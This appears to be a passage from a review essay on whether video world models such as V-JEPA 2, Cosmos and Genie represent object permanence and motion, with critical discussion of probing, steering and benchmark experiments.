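Surprise scores do not separate these abilities well. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that V-JEPA 2's prediction error on films of magic tricks followed the amount of movement in the picture, not the moments that viewers had rated as surprising. They therefore built a test that examines what the model predicts for the hidden region itself.

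### The belief probe

The test uses simple animations in which a ball rolls along a straight row at a steady speed. At a set moment, each clip splits into two versions. The ball keeps rolling in one and vanishes in the other. The versions are identical outside the strip where the ball would travel.

The encoder processes about half a second of the ball in view, followed by frames from which the researchers have removed the strip. The predictor then infers a representation $\hat{z}$ of the missing strip. The encoder also processes both complete versions, giving reference representations of the strip with the ball, $z_{\text{present}}$, and without it, $z_{\text{absent}}$. Every 0.27 seconds, or two frames, the researchers compare $\hat{z}$ with both references in the small area where the ball should be at that moment. They report the percentage of 60 scenes in which $\hat{z}$ is nearer to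 $z_{\text{present}}$.

Xie and Alanwar call this a belief probe. It involves no trained classifier, unlike an ordinary probe, and "belief" means only which way the prediction leans. They also report how far it leans, as a signed distance:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

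Suppose the prediction is 0.48 from the reference without the ball and 0.52 from the one with it, and the references are 1.0 apart. Then $e = (0.48 - 0.52)/1.0 = -0.04$. The scene counts as "absent" because the prediction is slightly nearer to the reference without the ball, even though it is almost midway between the two. If the two distances were swapped, $e$ would be 0.04 and the scene would count as "present".

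The percentages mean little without a control in which no ball ever appears. The control measures any bias towards "present" that is unrelated to memory. A predictor can also be biased towards "empty". A model with no memory would probably fill the strip with background, which resembles the empty version, so it would score near zero rather than 50 per cent. A score of 40 per cent can therefore be evidence of some memory.

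### How quickly V-JEPA 2 loses the ball

Meta released V-JEPA 2 in several sizes, and Xie and Alanwar tested three. The table gives the percentage of scenes counted as "present" for the middle one, ViT-H. In the stationary clips, the ball stops shortly before it is hidden, so the model has no motion to extrapolate. The "copy" rows give the score of a rule that reuses the encoder's last view of the same place.

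| Seconds since the ball was visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving ball, never shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Stationary ball, never shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

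The score for the moving ball fell from 92 per cent to zero in one step. The other model sizes did little better, with the smallest falling from 58 per cent to zero and the largest from 98 to 17. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H kept a stationary ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average, against at most 7 per cent in the control, so it does keep something. But copying the last view, which involves no concept of an object, scored about 97 per cent over the same period.

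The drop to zero exaggerates how much information disappears. For the moving ball, $e$ fell only from 0.014 to −0.030, and the control stood at −0.094, so the prediction still differed from one for a scene without a ball. Xie and Alanwar also measured where the prediction lay on a line from the empty version, at 0, to the version with the ball, at 1. It was at 0.48 after 0.27 seconds and 0.33 after nearly three seconds, while the control stayed near 0.14. The figure was close to the control when the ball had left the picture instead of being hidden, so the remaining information was specific to the hidden ball's position.

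A faint trace is closer to remembering than to expecting. It could also be a compromise that a predictor trained to reduce its error might produce when two outcomes are possible. To learn how a given value of $e$ relates to uncertainty, researchers would have to run the probe on a model whose correct probabilities they knew. Xie and Alanwar have not done this.

The result also depends on how much of the rest of the picture is visible. The main test hides only the strip, whereas V-JEPA's training hides about 90 per cent of each clip. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid the block ahead of the ball in every frame, as training does, and removed a random 90 per cent of most of the remaining picture. ViT-H then kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with 87 to 100 per cent of scenes counted as "present". The control scored 70 per cent in the first step and 2 per cent after that. The smallest and largest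 models still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

So ViT-H can use the ball's past, but mostly doesn't when the surrounding picture is available. One explanation is that the predictor fills a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same instant. In another test that fits this idea, the researchers made the strip visible again for the last four frames, with the ball in it. A person who saw the ball before and after it was hidden would assume that it had been there in between. For ViT-H, this affected only the step right next to the visible frames, where the score rose from zero to 15 per cent. The explanation is unproven. The training experiments are evidence against blaming the way V-JEPA hides blocks, because predictors that Xie and Alanwar trained with the same kind of mask kept track of a moving ball for over a second.

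### Information the encoder has and the predictor drops

The ball could also disappear from the prediction because the encoder never represented it well. To test this, Xie and Alanwar used clips in which an opaque box closes over the ball and slides away. For the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip, a linear probe on the encoder's representation of the closed box detected whether there was a ball inside with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so its representation of the closed box can include information from earlier frames that show the ball. That information would not last beyond the clip, but the predictor had access to the same frames.

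The predictor had to infer what was inside the box when it opened. Its output was nearer to the version with the ball in 5 per cent of scenes after half a second, 2 per cent after one second and none after two. The comparison might have been unfair, since a trained probe can be more sensitive than a measure of distance, so the researchers applied a probe trained on the encoder to the predictor's output. The probe found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none later.

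A new probe, trained on the predictor's output itself, separated these scenes from the controls almost perfectly, so the output does differ depending on whether a ball went into the box. But the output lacks the encoder's pattern for a ball at that location. Someone who ran only the new probe would wrongly conclude that the predictor represents the hidden ball in the sense that matters for prediction.

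This division between encoder and predictor held for animated boxes but not for real hands. The researchers added a coin to film of an open palm that then closed. The encoder itself lost most of the information about the coin once the palm closed. A probe on the encoder detected the coin with 75 to 89 per cent accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 per cent afterwards, where guessing would give 50.

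### Pixels, tokens and a sliding box

V-JEPA 2 predicts representations, so the researchers adapted the probe for models that predict something else. For VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, they compared the reconstructed strip with the pixels of each version. The larger VideoMAE model reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller models did not reconstruct it at all.

Cosmos predicts video tokens, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens of an opened box with a ball inside and of an empty one. In one control, the box had never contained a ball. In the other, the exit control, a ball left the picture as the box closed. When the box stayed still, Cosmos favoured a ball inside more strongly than it did in the exit control in 97 per cent of scenes after about one second and in 87 per cent after two. When the box moved, the figures were 53 and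 23 per cent.

When the moving box was compared only with a box that had never contained a ball, Cosmos seemed to remember the ball in 90 per cent of scenes after one second. The exit control changes this conclusion, because Cosmos gave at least as much weight to a ball in the box when the ball had left the picture. Having processed a ball earlier, the model predicted one somewhere in the scene, and this looked like memory of what was in the box.

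Neither V-JEPA 2 nor Cosmos tied the ball's position to the moving box, despite their different training. The comparison with Cosmos used only 30 scenes, at a lower resolution than the model was trained on, and nobody has explained why its score for the moving box fell so far below half. All the curves in the study come from one style of animation, with one row and one speed, so they do not show how these models would treat a cup that passes behind a kettle in a real kitchen.

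### Training the missing expectation

If permanence is missing mainly from the predictor, training may be able to add it there. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on animated scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens, and left the encoder unchanged. Before training, the predictor favoured a ball inside the moving box in at most 5 per cent of scenes. Afterwards it did so in 100 per cent, even when the ball had been hidden for nearly three seconds, and both controls were at zero. A high score was to be expected because the test scenes came from the same animation program as the training scenes, but the score was still 85 to 97 per cent with natural video as the background.

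Accuracy on IntPhys, the benchmark of matched possible and impossible clips, rose from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. This is not good evidence that the model had learned a general lesson about hidden objects, because accuracy also rose, to 94.3 per cent, when the researchers repeated the training with the inside of the box visible, so that it no longer taught containment. The predictor from this control training still mostly failed to keep a ball in a closed box.

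They then made two more versions of the training scenes, one in which nothing moved and one in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame, so that only the background persisted. The table compares these predictors on a hidden moving ball and on IntPhys. The researchers scored IntPhys in two ways, by always giving the model two frames of context and by trying several context lengths and keeping the smallest error.

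| Training scenes | Moving ball counted as present at 1.07 s (%) | IntPhys, two frames (%) | IntPhys, smallest error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 3 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| Objects move normally | 88 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Nothing moves | 18 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| Objects jump at random | 58 | 88.7 | 91.0 |

A higher IntPhys score is poor evidence that a model has acquired object permanence. With two frames of context, nearly half of the gain on IntPhys came from training on scenes in which no object persisted. Becoming used to animated clips could explain that part. Training on scenes in which nothing moved raised the IntPhys score almost as much as training on normal motion, but left the predictor poor at following a hidden moving ball. The order of the last two rows also changes with the scoring method. Xie and Alanwar's version of the smallest-error method does not reproduce the scores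 that Garrido and colleagues published, so it is useful only for comparing these models with one another. The container training brought no gain on the harder scenes of IntPhys 2.

### Is an installed habit the concept?

A video model's expectation about a hidden object could be like a person's even though it came from training. Infants may also learn some of their expectations from experience, and if the model's expectation worked in every situation where a person's does, it should be called an expectation too. The comparison depends on how far the trained habit extends and whether it responds to the same evidence as a person's expectation would.

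The predictor learned from clips of real hands, some in which the hand closed over a coin and some in which there had never been a coin. On new clips, it correctly predicted a coin in the reopened hand 75 per cent of the time. But when someone had taken the coin away before the hand closed, it predicted a coin 100 per cent of the time. It had learned to predict a coin if the hand had held one earlier, and a test with only the first two kinds of clip would have mistaken this for object permanence.

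In other experiments, the smallest V-JEPA 2 learned to keep either a moving or a stationary ball in mind while it was hidden, but not reliably both. After the researchers continued training it on natural video with its usual kind of mask, it kept a hidden moving ball for over a second, but after about the same time it kept a stationary one in only 15 to 37 per cent of scenes. When they added a few container scenes and masks that hide a region from some moment until the end of the clip, the model kept the stationary ball every time but usually placed the moving ball where it had last been visible, as if it had stopped behind the screen. A person needs only one idea for both cases, that the ball is still there and keeps doing what it was doing.

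The container training also led the predictor to favour a ball in the strip even when the end of the clip showed the strip empty. It did so in 65 to 100 per cent of scenes during the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A person would have reason to doubt that the ball had stayed. A different predictor, trained on natural video, did revise its output in this test.

These results suggest that the models have learned several narrow habits more than a single concept of a lasting object. Human infants also begin with only part of the adult concept, expecting continuity but not inertia, so this is a weaker objection to models sharing human concepts than it may seem. But infants later connect their expectations, and it is unclear whether more training of this kind would lead a model to do the same.

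Xie and Alanwar removed the shortcut with the coin by adding training clips in which the coin was taken away and by training the encoder as well as the predictor. The model then separated all three cases on film of people who were not in its training data, though the test had only four events and only two of them included a removed coin. The same training apparently made the model's predictions for other objects worse, as its IntPhys accuracy fell to about 27 and 31 per cent in two runs, well below chance.

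### A larger course in permanence

Zhang and colleagues tried training on far more varied scenes. They wrote 150 programs that produce short 3D animations, 90 about permanence and 60 about solidity. Objects roll through tunnels, curtains close over them, and drawers, carts and cups carry them out of view. Other scenes test whether a ball stops at a hole too small for it, falls when its support slides away, or scatters other balls on impact. Each program varies the colours, lighting and arrangement to make 10,000 clips, for a total of 1.5 million.

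Each five-second clip is split in the middle, just before the important event. The model receives the first half with a written description and generates the second half. PWM-WROP is a 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 trained on these clips. Twenty people compared its videos with those of 13 other models, two at a time, without knowing which model had made each one.

PWM-WROP came third with a rating of 1679.5, on a scale like the one used for chess players. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first with 1723.6, but their lead is too small to be reliable with only about 50 comparisons per model. Among models that, like PWM-WROP, continue a video from its last frame, the next best was Grok Imagine with 1457.0, so PWM-WROP should win about 78 per cent of comparisons between the two. PWM-WROP ranked first on scenes where a moving screen covers an object, third on those with containers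 and eighth on those with collisions.

One container scene has three cups on a turntable, with a ball under the cup at the front. The turntable makes half a turn, which takes that cup to the back. PWM-WROP's video lifted the correct cup and revealed the ball. Seedance 2.5, which came fourth overall, turned the table correctly but then lifted the cup now at the front and showed the ball there. Its video kept the ball at the same point on the screen instead of moving it with its cup.

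These results do not show how much the training helped, because the original Cosmos 3 model that the researchers started from is not in the ranking. A larger model in the same family came eleventh, but the researchers ran it as a video editor, which repaints the clip it receives instead of continuing it. Seven of the 13 rivals worked this way and could hardly show an event that happens after the clip ends. The raters also judged permanence together with natural motion and agreement with the description.

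The test questions came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, and the researchers report no test on other scenes. PWM-WROP may have learned a general expectation about hidden objects, or only how these 150 kinds of animation usually continue. A fair test would leave whole programs, or all the container scenes, out of training and then compare the model with its original version on them. Xie and Alanwar's controls suggest that the difference could be large, since much of their gain on IntPhys came without teaching permanence.

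### Worlds that users can walk around in

Some generators produce worlds that a user can explore, where a hidden object may come back into view whenever the user turns around. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates such worlds frame by frame from a written description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, claim that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute. In their example, a group of trees beside a building looks the same each time it returns to view. They call this consistency emergent because the model receives no 3D map of the scene.

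According to the same account, the model uses the frames it generated earlier when a user revisits a place. This is enough to explain the trees, because they stay where they are and the model only has to show them again. The example is good evidence of memory, but it does not test whether anything continues to happen out of view.

Later reports put the limit lower than several minutes. According to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, Google said at a conference for game developers that the model keeps a world consistent for about a minute, after which the scene quickly breaks down. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* gives a limit of two minutes for Genie 4, which Google announced on 27 October 2026, and says this is double Genie 3's. The figures may measure different things, since a world can look coherent for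 longer than the model can recall any one part of it.

Google's *Genie 4 is now available* lists long-term scene permanence among the challenges Google's researchers are still working on. According to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, DeepMind acknowledges that details and object permanence can drift in longer sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* describes objects that abruptly change or vanish, but it is an opinion article, not a controlled test. A separate Gemini model checks Genie 4's generated frames and helps keep events coherent, so an object's persistence may not be due to the video generator alone.

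Independent researchers have tested other generators on the harder problem of tracking events that continue out of view. If the camera turns away from a rolling ball and returns three seconds later, the ball should be further along. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models and found that they typically resume an event at the point where the camera left it. Similarly, the V-JEPA 2 predictor placed a hidden moving ball where it was last visible. In Wan, the only model family for which the 2026 study gives figures, increasing the size from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered the score for the state of returning objects from 0.66 to 0.62. These results don't measure Genie's performance, but they show why its trees, which stay still, are too easy a test.

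Adding memory does not necessarily solve this. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests whether video models continue a process while it cannot be seen, and notes that models with an added memory or 3D map are strongly biased towards static scenes. A stored picture of a burning candle remains a good record of the table under it, but becomes less accurate about the candle's height the longer the camera is away.

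*World Observer* (2026) objects that such tests rely on an AI model to judge whether a returning object looks natural, although the right answer depends on where the object went while out of view. A ball can reappear in a place that looks plausible but that it could not have reached. According to Lin's *Persistent Computational State* (2026), people gave 2,547 of the verdicts in the study of 23 models, but they too can judge only what appears on the screen. A stricter test would use events with a known outcome, such as a ball rolling at a steady speed.

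Lin also argues that researchers have blamed the models for failures partly caused by the software that runs them. This software usually discards a model's internal state after each request, on the assumption that the state can be recomputed. Lin holds that this is false for many world models, so when a program returns to an earlier viewpoint, the server may have already deleted the scene. In that case, saving the state would restore the scene as it was, but the model would still have to update the ball's position for the time that had passed.

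## How motion and physics are represented inside video models

The physics engine of a video game stores a few numbers for each object, such as its position and velocity, and reuses them across calculations. The same velocity determines where a ball moves, whether it hits a wall and how hard it bounces. A network that judges physical events well might similarly have separate variables for speed, direction and objects that it reuses from task to task. Or it might compute something different for each kind of judgment, with no single quantity that represents the ball's velocity.

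Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for motion variables such as velocity and acceleration in the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. If the encoders worked like a physics engine, velocity would occupy only a few dimensions of the representation, and the network would compute acceleration from velocity. It would also use the same motion variables to track a ball and to judge whether an event is possible. They report that none of these predictions held, though some of their tests could have missed an existing physics engine.

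### Where possible and impossible come apart

An encoder is a stack of layers, each of which revises the representation from the previous layer. Joseph and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible from impossible events, using labelled clips from IntPhys. In the early layers, the probes were about 50 per cent accurate, little better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent. It was highest in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The researchers call the region of the jump the *Physics Emergence Zone*. Accuracy jumped similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2 model, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

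The zone's name may overstate what probes can read there. Probes for counting objects or classifying still images showed no such jump, but probes that told normal clips from clips with shuffled frames did. An IntPhys violation is also a sudden break between one frame and the next, as when a cube turns into a cone. In this zone, probes may therefore be detecting a general sensitivity to whether successive frames fit together.

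Other studies found the change at a different depth or not at all. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed several models a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the way through their layers. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. A small nonlinear probe on V-JEPA 2 got 16 per cent of scenes right at a quarter of the depth and 54 per cent at three-quarters. On a second set of clips, V-JEPA 2's best score came from its last layer, where Joseph and colleagues found a decline. Four depths are too few to locate a jump exactly, but these results suggest that the change at one third of the depth has more to do with IntPhys than with video models in general.

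In VideoMAE-base, a small network with 12 layers, accuracy on IntPhys barely improves after the first layer. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports 69.8 per cent at the first layer and 70.1 per cent at the best one.

The kind of probe matters as much as the layer. On IntPhys 2, the original VideoMAE scored 31 per cent with Punzo and colleagues' linear probe and 74 per cent with one that can compare different moments of the clip. This moved it from last to first among the six models they tested. Some of the higher score may come from the more complex probe rather than from VideoMAE, though.

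*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports that linear probes on single clips from IntPhys 2 do little or no better than guessing. Accuracy was 57.9 per cent for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2 per cent for VideoMAE-v2, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A probe on the same representations could identify which of four colour and brightness versions of a clip had been used more than 95 per cent of the time.

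A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that information is missing. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on the output of each V-JEPA 2 layer. The middle layers gave the best surprise scores, but even the first layer gave good ones. The predictor could evidently compute the information that the linear probe had failed to extract.

The layer where physical information is easiest to read is not necessarily the most important one. In the video generator Wan-1.3B, Esmati and colleagues could best tell possible from impossible clips at block 22 of 30. But when they added noise to one block at a time, plausibility fell most for blocks 3 to 5. The network may determine how things move early on and only later convert the result into a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

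### Speed, direction and acceleration

To study motion, Joseph and colleagues made 392 clips of a single ball, filmed from above, rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards.

In the early layers, information about the direction of motion is spread in fragments over the small patches into which the network divides the picture, and a probe trained on one half of the frame fails on the other half. In the smallest V-JEPA 2 model tested, this changes between layers 7 and 8 of 24. From then on, many single patches contain enough information to determine the direction, and a probe trained on one half works on the other. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that a video model has something like a human concept, because a person also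 recognises leftward motion as the same thing wherever it happens.

It is less clear that the network represents each object's direction separately, as a physics engine would. In scenes with several moving objects, direction became more readable at about the same depth, but the probes recovered the objects' individual velocities poorly. The plotted values of $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe accounts for, all stay below about 0.4, compared with 0.97 for the direction of the single ball.

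The early appearance of speed may be weak evidence that a model has learned physics. A fast ball changes more of the picture between frames than a slow one, so a simple function of the pixels could give a fair estimate of speed without any learning. Such a variable would not count as part of a *learned* world model under the definition that Li and colleagues proposed.

Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, which Joseph and colleagues take as evidence that the network does not derive one from the other. Their clips can't establish this, because a probe could get the acceleration right by reading the average speed. In every acceleration clip, the ball starts at rest and gains speed steadily for two-thirds of a second, so doubling the acceleration doubles both the distance covered and the average speed. Clips in which balls with different accelerations cover the same distance would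 separate acceleration from average speed.

The internal states of video generators also contain information about motion. Esmati and colleagues used the internal states of three generators to recover a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an $R^2$ between 0.88 and about 1. Nobody had trained the generators to output either quantity.

### Does judging an event reuse the direction of motion?

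A physics engine would need the ball's direction of motion to detect that the ball had turned around for no reason. If V-JEPA 2 works the same way, its representation of whether an event is possible might partly overlap with its representation of direction. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the geometry of the two representations.

The smallest V-JEPA 2 model's representation has 1,024 numbers, so the weights of a linear probe define an arrow in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Moving the representation along the arrow raises the probe's output, and moving it at right angles to the arrow has no effect on the output. The researchers fitted a probe for direction of motion, removed everything that lay along its arrows, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this until the probes stopped working. Together, the arrows span a *subspace*, just as two arrows from the same point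 span a flat sheet. The researchers built a second subspace the same way, using probes for possible and impossible events.

The angle between two subspaces is 0 degrees if one lies inside the other and 90 if they are perpendicular. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 dimensions and the possibility subspace had 15. The average angle between them was 69 degrees, and 12.9 per cent of the possibility subspace lay within the direction subspace.

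That may sound like some overlap, but chance alone would produce as much. A random subspace with $k$ of a space's $d$ dimensions contains, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of any other subspace:

$$\frac{k}{d} = \frac{136}{1024} \approx 13.3\%$$

Two random subspaces of these sizes would also lie about 69 degrees apart. The result held at every layer and for speed, where the angle was about 80 degrees because the subspace was smaller.

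A network could use an object's direction of motion to judge whether an event is possible even if it represents direction and possibility separately, so the separation does not support Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that the network does not reuse direction. A car's speedometer and its speed warning light are separate signals, and a probe would show them at right angles, even though the car's speed determines when the light turns on. A physics engine that flagged impossible events would also store the flag separately from the velocities used to compute it. To find out whether the network uses direction, researchers would have to erase the information about direction and check whether judgments of possibility get worse.

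In a transformer, each patch gathers information from other patches through *attention*. In the Physics Emergence Zone, some attention components draw mainly on patches nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches in that zone only, then measured how well probes could read direction, possibility and, as a control, the content of still photographs from ImageNet.

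| Links blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | IntPhys (% correct) | ImageNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space (up to 7 patches) | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time (up to 3 steps) | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both (3 patches, 1 step) | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Accuracy on IntPhys fell almost to chance when patches could not exchange information with their own or nearby moments, while accuracy on photographs fell only a little. But a clip has just eight time steps, so this mask removes about two-thirds of all the links in time. When the researchers blocked only a patch's own step and the one on either side, IntPhys accuracy barely changed, at 76.4 per cent. The test shows, as expected, that judging an event depends on combining different moments, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the unusually local links to do this.

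The table also provides better evidence than the angle does that the two abilities are separate. Blocking links in time left the ball's direction fairly readable, but judgments of possibility collapsed. Blocking a few links of both kinds made direction almost unreadable, but IntPhys accuracy stayed above chance. The comparison would be cleaner if both measurements came from the same clips. The probes read direction from clips of the ball filmed from above, and possibility from IntPhys.

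Hristov and colleagues looked for another kind of reuse, a single variable for physical impossibility that V-JEPA 2 applies in every scene. If the model had one, changing an event from possible to impossible should move its representation the same way each time. Across 57 scenes from IntPhys 2, the effects of changing colour or brightness became consistent in the deeper layers, but the effects of changing possible events to impossible ones were little more consistent than the differences between shuffled pairs of clips. However, the scenes contain four kinds of violation, and a model could have a good variable for each without having one for all of them. V-JEPA 2 also does badly on these scenes, so failing to find a general variable there is only weak evidence about IntPhys, where it does well.

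### Changing the direction a network represents

Joseph and colleagues found an orderly arrangement of direction-sensitive units at the end of the Physics Emergence Zone. Many respond most strongly to one direction of motion and gradually less as the ball's path turns away from it, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. Neurons in the motion areas of the primate brain have a similar arrangement.

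The researchers then tried to change the represented direction, a technique called *steering*, by altering the numbers at layer 8 so that their probes would read a chosen angle. The average error stayed above 80 degrees when they used one probe, about the same as making no change, but fell below 0.5 degrees when they used all the probes together.

The second figure overstates their control, because the same probes determined the change and measured its success. In a stricter test, they worked out the change from 240 clips and measured the result with a new probe fitted to 103 other clips. The error fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees with 20 probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with one to five. The drop with 20 probes is still a clear effect, and the test confirms that no single arrow controls direction.

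Any system would need at least two arrows to set any angle on a circle, because moving along a single arrow can only shift a path one way or the opposite way, such as more upward or more downward. The need for 20 probes is more interesting, though it may be partly due to the clips, which contain only eight directions. Other features vary with direction, such as which edge of the picture the ball approaches, and some of the later probes may read these features instead of more of the network's own variable for direction.

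The steering experiment also tests only V-JEPA 2's representation. A new probe reads the new angle from it, but the experiment doesn't show that the model then predicts the ball in a different place. So it has not yet shown that this part of the world model is *causal* in Li and colleagues' sense.

Alam claims stronger control with much less effort. He took the weights $w$ of a probe that separates possible from impossible clips at layer 5 of VideoMAE-base, scaled them to length one, and added a multiple $\alpha$ of the result to the network's representation $h$. This is a *concept activation vector*. With $\alpha = 5$, the probe rated every clip as impossible, and with $\alpha = -5$ it rated every clip as possible. But the same probe supplied the vector and measured the effect, so its score had to change:

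$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) = w \cdot h + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

The probe's score rises by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ regardless of what the clip contains or whether the network uses the information the probe detects, so a direction for the presence of a cat would pass the same test.

Alam also reports that adding the vector works at layers 0 to 5 but not at layers 6 to 11, and infers that the representation of physics is localised at or before layer 5. But the probe reads layer 5, so a vector added at a later layer can't affect it. To show that the vector changes the model's predictions, he would need to measure a later output, such as the pixels that VideoMAE fills in.

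Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with a transformer trained on simulations of physical equations instead of video. They report that low-dimensional changes to that model's internal state corresponded to recognisable physical phenomena. They infer that whether a network has compact physical variables depends on its training data and its task. They may be right, but the two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Switching a phenomenon on or off is also simpler than setting an angle.

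### Sorting a representation into symbols

Researchers must choose in advance which variables a probe will test for. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tried instead to derive categories from V-JEPA 2's own representations. He trained a small module to assign each patch's representation to one of eight symbols, without labels for what the clips showed, and left the encoder unchanged. He then labelled each clip with its most common symbol and compared pairs of activities chosen to represent physical differences. Archery and bowling represented different grips, kite flying and high jumping different object shapes, and marching and archery regular and irregular motion.

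One symbol dominated in all five activities. It was the most common in nearly all archery clips, about 90 per cent of bowling clips and about 70 per cent of marching clips. Liu reports that the differences are highly significant, and suggests that the activities share a core of physical structure and that motion over time makes the most difference.

The samples are too small to support this. There were only nine or ten clips per activity, and the difference between archery and bowling is a single clip. Even the largest difference, three of ten marching clips against none for archery, would arise by chance about one time in five. The reported significance comes from treating the 1,568 patches of each clip as independent observations, which Liu acknowledges they are not. The shared symbol may also result from using only eight symbols, or from backgrounds that fill most of the picture. Since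 archery and bowling differ in scenery as well as grip, even a reliable difference between them would not show that a symbol stands for a physical variable.

### Rules of thumb or a physics engine

Joseph and colleagues conclude that their findings favour the view that people judge physical events by rules of thumb rather than by running something like a physics engine. This overinterprets the geometry. A rule of thumb specifies which facts a judgment depends on, such as the height of a stack. A code spread over many dimensions is a way of storing facts, and either a rule or a simulation could use it. The primate brain stores direction in a similar code, so if people do have a physics engine, it probably uses spread-out codes too. Storing motion as speed and direction doesn't count against an engine either, because together they determine velocity.

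Experiments that change one relevant fact at a time are more informative. Hristov and colleagues animated a sphere above either a solid platform or an opening. V-JEPA 2 predicted the representation of the last 36 frames from the first 12. In those later frames, the sphere either stopped at the platform's height or fell past it. Each ending was shown with each setup, so some videos showed the sphere falling through the platform or stopping in midair over the opening. V-JEPA 2's average error was larger when the sphere stopped, whether or not the platform was there. A rule that falling things keep falling would produce this pattern, but a physics engine with a variable for solid support should not. Stopping may be harder for the model to predict for some unrelated reason, but the result is more direct evidence about whether it uses rules of thumb than any angle between subspaces.

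Joseph and colleagues also studied only encoders. An engine's main job is to carry a scene forward in time, which the predictor does in V-JEPA 2. Since the predictor can lose track of a hidden ball that the encoder still represents, the encoder could contain excellent variables for motion that the predictor uses badly. The predictor may also compute good variables that the encoder lacks.

Psychologists disagree about whether the human mind has a physics engine, so even a clear finding that V-JEPA 2 has none would not settle whether it represents motion as people do.

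## Accurate predictions without the expected model

Johannes Kepler could work out where Mars would be without any theory of gravitational force. In the early 17th century he found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and anyone who has fitted the ellipse to a planet's past positions can use it to predict later ones. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For one planet going round a much heavier sun, the two methods give the same positions, so correct predictions can't show which method produced them. Only Newton's method can also be used to calculate how strongly the sun pulls on the planet, or where the planet would go if a passing star disturbed it.

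A neural network that predicts planetary positions might use either method or neither. The same doubt applies to a video model that correctly predicts where a ball will emerge from behind a screen.

### Board positions and taxi routes

In 2022, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and others trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs by trapping them. The network learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules. Using small nonlinear probes, the researchers could tell from its internal state which discs lay on which squares. When they altered that state to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked if they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network's simple way of storing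 the discs had been hard to see when they were labelled black or white, as most people would label them.

In a less encouraging study from 2024, a team led by Keyon Vafa trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible, but the street map the team reconstructed from their routes contained streets that do not exist, some with impossible directions or running over the top of others. The team also tested detours. A driver who knows the map can find a way around a closed road, but many of the networks' routes failed even when detours were rare. Networks trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on efficient ones, presumably because their training data included more of the situations that a detour creates.

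### Testing how a network extrapolates

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. The test trains a network further on a few examples of a new task (*fine-tuning*) and examines how the network extends them. It does not read the network's internal state, as a linear probe does. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. For example, a physicist who knows Newton's theory and learns the force on a planet at a few points would look for a rule that involves mass and distance.

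In the simplest case, a counter moves along a row of five squares. Each step is left, right or stay, and a network trained on long lists of steps has learned to predict which steps can come next. The lists "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both lead from the first square to the second. The researchers give every square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists, and have it label new ones. They do this with 100 sets of labels.

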